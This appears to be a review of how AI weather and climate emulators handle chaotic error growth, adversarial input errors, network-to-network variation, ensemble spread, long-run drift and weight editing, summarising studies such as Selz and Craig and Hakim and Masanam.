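Because the atmosphere is chaotic, two simulations that start almost identically should have completely different weather after about two weeks. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how the differences grow. In the first 6 to 12 hours, they grow extremely fast in thunderstorms and other areas of rain, until the clouds in the two simulations no longer match. Waves in the surrounding air and air flowing out of the storms then spread the differences over larger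 areas. After about two days, the differences grow more slowly, doubling roughly once a day.

Very small errors grow faster than larger ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. Each time the starting error is halved, the useful forecast gets longer by a smaller amount. If errors always doubled once a day, each halving would add a full day, and cutting the error to a thousandth would add ten days. In the German physics-based model ICON, Selz and Craig found a limit of 12 to 13 days, however accurate the starting data.

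An emulator that barely reacts to a tiny disturbance is therefore wrong about the atmosphere, even though its insensitivity looks like robustness. Its forecasts from slightly different starting weather will stay similar for too long, making the outcome look more certain than it is. A faithful emulator should amplify small disturbances at the right speed and in the right places, without changing its long-term averages.

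### The missing butterfly effect

*Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reported the first test of this kind, on Pangu-Weather. The model missed the fast early error growth entirely, but it roughly agreed with physics-based models when the starting errors were as large as those in today's forecasts.

In a 2026 study, Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, including NeuralGCM. They ran five forecasts with each model from the weather of 26 June 2021, with starting conditions that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in today's starting data. They looked for six signs of the butterfly effect. In some models, numerical noise (small random errors from the computation itself) greatly affected the results.

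| Sign | ICON | AI models without numerical noise | AI models with numerical noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in the first 12 hours | Very fast | Slow, or a slight decrease | Faster, by varying amounts |
| Where the differences grow | Where it rains | No close link to rain | No close link to rain |
| Similarity to error patterns in ordinary forecasts | Low | High | Varies |
| Scale of the largest differences after 12 hours | The smallest the model can resolve | Large | Some shift to small scales |
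| Winds that drive the growth | Mostly outflow | Mostly rotating winds | Mostly rotating winds |
| Limit to forecasting | 12–13 days | None | 15–17 days in the clearest cases |

GraphCast and GenCast produced such noise, but Pangu-Weather and Aurora did not. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM produced it on graphics processors, where they calculate with lower precision, but not on conventional processors. Fast growth of small perturbations alone is poor evidence that a model has learned the butterfly effect, because rounding errors can also cause such growth.

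Selz and Craig suspect that the training data are the cause. The errors in reanalyses are about a thousand times as large as the disturbances in their test, so a network can't learn from reanalyses how tiny differences grow. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same fault in networks trained on a physics-based model's output, which has no observation errors. Their more general explanation is that the training data are too coarse to include small, fast processes.

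They tested this with Lorenz 96, a simplified chaotic system in which 8 slow variables represent large-scale weather and 256 fast ones represent small-scale processes. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast them well but did not reproduce the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. A network of the same design trained on every variable at every time step did reproduce it, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. A network trained on coarse data can therefore learn the average effect of the fast processes without the rapid error growth they cause.

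Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. It has separate versions that advance by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the 24-hour version, tiny disturbances grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour version, the disturbances grew fast, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This evidence is weaker than the Lorenz experiment, because the 1-hour version takes 24 times as many steps and each step adds its own error. Disturbances in the 1-hour version also did not always grow fastest where it rained.

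Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so a physics-based model run in reverse soon becomes unstable. But a network trained on daily ERA5 maps reconstructed past weather with useful accuracy for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a similar network that predicted future weather. Both had learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the processes missing from this smoother system may matter most for climate emulators, which also train on coarse data. So far the concern is about extremes and responses to new conditions, since emulators trained on coarse data reproduce many average features of the climate.

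Newer AI weather models use random numbers to generate a range of forecasts from one starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them, again from 26 June 2021. In all four, the differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. This was clearest in NeuralGCM, whose forecasts differed too little at scales of about 400 km and remained too similar. In the other three, the differences at that scale were already about as large at the start as in a physics-based system, which left no room for growth. Random numbers can therefore produce a realistic spread without reproducing the process that creates it in the atmosphere.

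### Following a larger disturbance

A model that mishandles tiny disturbances can still respond sensibly to larger ones. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added local disturbances to Pangu-Weather and followed them. They started from the average weather of a season, x̄, and kept it from changing by subtracting the change that the network N would make to it in one step:

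x(t + 1) = N(x(t)) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f.

Here f is an optional push at every step, such as extra heating. With no disturbance, x stays at x̄ forever, so any change comes from the disturbance. Hakim and Masanam expected the whole globe to respond at once, because nothing in the training had prevented this. Instead, the disturbances spread at realistic speeds in all four experiments:

- Weak heating of the tropical atmosphere, by 0.1 °C a day, set off waves that reached the middle latitudes and grew for 20 days.
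- A trough of low pressure over the western North Pacific developed into a chain of storms with realistic fronts.
- When the pressure pattern changed but the winds did not, air first flowed towards the low pressure. Over about six hours it turned until it blew around the low, as the Earth's rotation requires.
- Weak lows in the tropical Atlantic became hurricanes only if they started more than about 5 hectopascals below normal. After Hakim and Masanam removed all water vapour from the air, a low that had become a hurricane died out.

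This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather has done more than memorize past weather maps, since the average states were smoother than any map in its training data. But the agreement is qualitative. Hakim and Masanam compared the results with theory and earlier studies, not with the same experiments run in a physics-based model.

### Errors chosen to mislead

GenCast is too sensitive to small errors in its starting data when someone chooses them deliberately. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) calculated errors that would produce a false forecast two days later, limiting them to 0.25% of the typical error in a short-range forecast. For 100 randomly chosen cities and towns, these errors raised the forecast temperature by 24.6 °C on average, wind speed by 31 metres per second, or rainfall over 12 hours by 221 mm. Much smaller errors were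 enough to create a false forecast of extreme weather.

Deliberately chosen errors could also hide real disasters. They removed Cyclone Amphan's heavy rain from a forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans. Even under ideal conditions, attempts to detect the errors succeeded less than 3.1% of the time.

Ordinary chaos is very unlikely to turn errors this small into a 25 °C change in two days, even though the atmosphere is more sensitive to some disturbances than to others. The result is more likely a worst case for a model with millions of inputs, where many tiny changes add up.

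This applies only partly to climate. Such an attack targets one place on one date, and the details of the starting weather soon stop mattering in a long simulation. But a climate emulator receives ocean temperature and greenhouse gas inputs throughout the run, so a small, persistent error in them could shift its simulated climate. A two-day forecast cannot test for this.

### Variation between trained networks

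Training data leave many of a network's weights undetermined, so two networks with similar scores can behave differently in a long simulation. All four copies of ACE2.5-ERA5 were of similar quality, but one of the four copies of ACE2 trained on SHiELD was much worse than the others. Four copies of each model are too few to show how often this happens.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, trained far more networks, 2,970 in total, to replace the formulas for convection, turbulence and radiation in a climate model of an ocean-covered planet. They trained 330 networks for each of nine designs. Networks of the same design differed in randomly chosen settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, as well as the random seed. Lin and colleagues then ran the climate model for a year with each network.

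The table shows six of the designs. The standard design takes as inputs relative humidity and the heating and moistening from the previous time step. The offline error is measured on stored data, and the temperature error is the median for runs that lasted the whole year.

| Design | Offline heating error (°C per day) | Runs that lasted a year | Temperature error (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 42.7% | 3.48 |
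| Trained on absolute instead of squared errors | 1.91 | 75.1% | 4.64 |
| Without dropout | 1.85 | 28.5% | 2.51 |
| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70.0% | 3.24 |
| Without the previous time step | 2.50 | 10.0% | 4.28 |
| Specific instead of relative humidity | 1.96 | 16.6% | 3.61 |

Stability and accuracy did not always improve together. Training on absolute errors made crashes much less common but the surviving runs less accurate, while removing dropout had the opposite effects. Both changes slightly improved the offline score. Training on three climates improved stability and accuracy without changing the offline score, even though the year-long runs simulated only one of those climates. Using relative humidity also reduced crashes in an unchanged climate. One possible reason is that a network's errors can push the simulated air outside the range of the training data, much as warming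 does.

Networks of the same design varied so much that comparing only a few could easily rank two designs wrongly. Lin and colleagues estimate that it would take about 312 networks per design to detect the accuracy gain from training on three climates, and 29 to detect the gain from removing dropout. Most studies of such networks test only a few. The results may exaggerate the effect of retraining alone, because the settings also varied and developers would normally discard the worst networks.

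Global emulators can also vary a great deal between networks in the same release. DLESyM v1.0 contains four atmosphere networks and four ocean networks. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* reports that the default pair made Arctic air 5.8 to 7.1 °C too warm. Switching to another of the ocean networks removed most of the excess in a one-year test.

### Whether ensemble spread warns of error

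If networks trained in different ways disagree, users at least know that some of them are wrong. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) measures disagreement among five of the AIMIP emulators and among five physics-based models. It separates internal variability, the difference between runs of the same model, from model uncertainty, the difference between the averages of different models. The next table gives both for monthly temperature over land, as variances in °C².

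| Models and conditions | Internal variability | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, 1979–2014 | 2.84 | 2.18 |
| Emulators, 1979–2014 | 2.37 | 0.73 |
| Emulators, 2015–2024 | 2.29 | 0.69 |
| Emulators, ocean 2 °C warmer | 2.60 | 1.42 |

The emulators disagreed much less than the physics-based models did, probably because they all learned the seasons from ERA5. Their combined temperature range was somewhat narrower than ERA5's, while the physics-based models' range was too wide by a larger margin. The missing butterfly effect is probably not the main reason for the narrow range, because decades-long simulations have plenty of time to diverge.

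The emulators' spread did not widen after their training data ended, although some of their errors grew. ACE2.1-ERA5 went from 0.09 °C too warm over land to 0.60 °C too cold, and DLESyM went from 0.19 to 0.40 °C too cold. The spread didn't reflect these errors partly because Landsberg and colleagues subtracted each model's average before calculating it, which removes any constant bias. Even with the bias included, the spread might not reveal an error that all the emulators shared.

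The warmer ocean increased the disagreement, and model uncertainty roughly doubled. This is a useful warning but not always a dependable one. When Landsberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with different months and with each model left out in turn, the lowest result was only 0.78, close to the historical value. Spread among models of a single design is also an imprecise guide, as Luo and colleagues found with their 20 copies of the North Atlantic network.

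### How long simulations drift or fail

A small error at each step can have very different consequences in a long simulation. Let e(t) be the error in a slowly changing quantity such as global mean temperature. Suppose that each step multiplies the existing error by a and adds a new error b:

e(t + 1) = a e(t) + b.

With six-hour steps and a new error of 0.001 °C each time, the outcome depends on a:

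- If a is 0.99, the error levels off at 0.1 °C.
- If a is 1, the error grows by about 1.5 °C a year.
- If a is 1.01, the error passes 100 °C within six months.

After one step, all three emulators have an error of 0.001 °C. After ten days, their errors are only about 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 °C. Training on one or two steps therefore barely penalizes drift, and short forecasts may not reveal it.

In a real emulator, *a* can change during the run as the simulated weather becomes less like the training data. For example, the Alfred Wegener Institute team found that Pangu-Weather's one-day forecasts cooled more when they started from a map the model had predicted than when they started from the ERA5 map for the same date. After ten days, the model's temperature maps had lost some fine detail. Smoothing ERA5 maps to imitate this loss reproduced most of the extra cooling. Each forecast thus made the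 next input smoother, which increased the cooling.

NeuralGCM failed in a different way. In the first runs of a version with a 1.4° grid, winds in the upper atmosphere converged and spread apart ever faster, and the simulation broke down after about four months. The neural network was amplifying these disturbances.

### Editing the weights

The team, which used language-model agents under human supervision, tried to prevent such failures without retraining. In NeuralGCM, six columns of weights in the final layer control how the network changes the winds on the three highest levels. Halving those weights kept the wind disturbances under control for a year, while three random changes of the same size to the same weights did not. Setting the weights to zero made the winds unrealistically strong.

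Halving the weights did not stop surface pressure from drifting upwards. The developers' own correction holds global pressure constant, but it had not prevented the breakdown on its own. With both changes, seven simulations ran for 5 to 11 years. In a separate 20-year test with the pressure correction, all six edited runs stayed within broad limits that the team chose after seeing the runs. No unedited run stayed within them for more than four years.

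Some of the edited runs still developed an unrealistic climate. In one, the air over the North Pole became persistently too cold, and after ten years the lower stratosphere was about 11 °C colder than in ERA5. Five other runs, which differed from this one only in their random numbers, stayed close to ERA5 throughout their 5 to 11 simulated years.

For Pangu-Weather, the team changed 6,144 weights that produce near-surface temperature. This shrank the average temperature error after 60 days from −2.09 to −0.78 °C across 24 starting dates, all within the training years. In ten-day forecasts for 2020–2023, the edit reduced the drift by only about 27%, no more than a constant correction did, so it may offset the cooling without removing its cause.

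Changing the weights of DLESyM's default ocean network reduced the model's global temperature error by 35% to 38%, but each edited run failed 9 to 26 of 80 checks on other aspects of its climate. The edits also made summer air over the Sahel less realistic.

### Stable runs with the wrong response

A stable emulator can still respond wrongly to warming, because stability and the response depend on different parts of the calculation. Let L be the change in land temperature and S the change in ocean temperature, and suppose that an emulator calculates

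L(t + 1) = aL(t) + cS.

If a is between 0 and 1, the land temperature settles for any value of c, at cS/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and an ocean 4 °C warmer, the land warms by 4.8 °C in an emulator with c = 0.12 but cools by 0.8 °C in one with c = −0.02. The two emulators are equally stable. With the ocean at its normal temperature, both return to normal at the same rate after any disturbance, so even a thousand-year run would not reveal the difference between them.

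Making an emulator more stable can weaken its response. If a developer reduces a from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing c, disturbances fade faster, but the land warms by 2.4 °C instead of 4.8 °C. An edit or correction that holds an emulator close to today's climate could have the same effect, so developers would need to repeat the warming tests afterwards.

Real emulators can also run stably and still respond incorrectly to changes in their inputs. ACE2.5-ERA5 stayed stable for 1,000 years despite its carbon dioxide shortcut, and ACE2.1-ERA5 completed every historical AIMIP run but simulated cooler land when the ocean warmed.

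Short tests can also miss an emulator's response to carbon dioxide. In the weight-editing study, changing carbon dioxide barely affected a six-hour forecast by ACE2-ERA5, but holding it fixed in a long run of the related ACE2-SHiELD removed about 86% of the 1995–2014 trend in mid-level pressure patterns.
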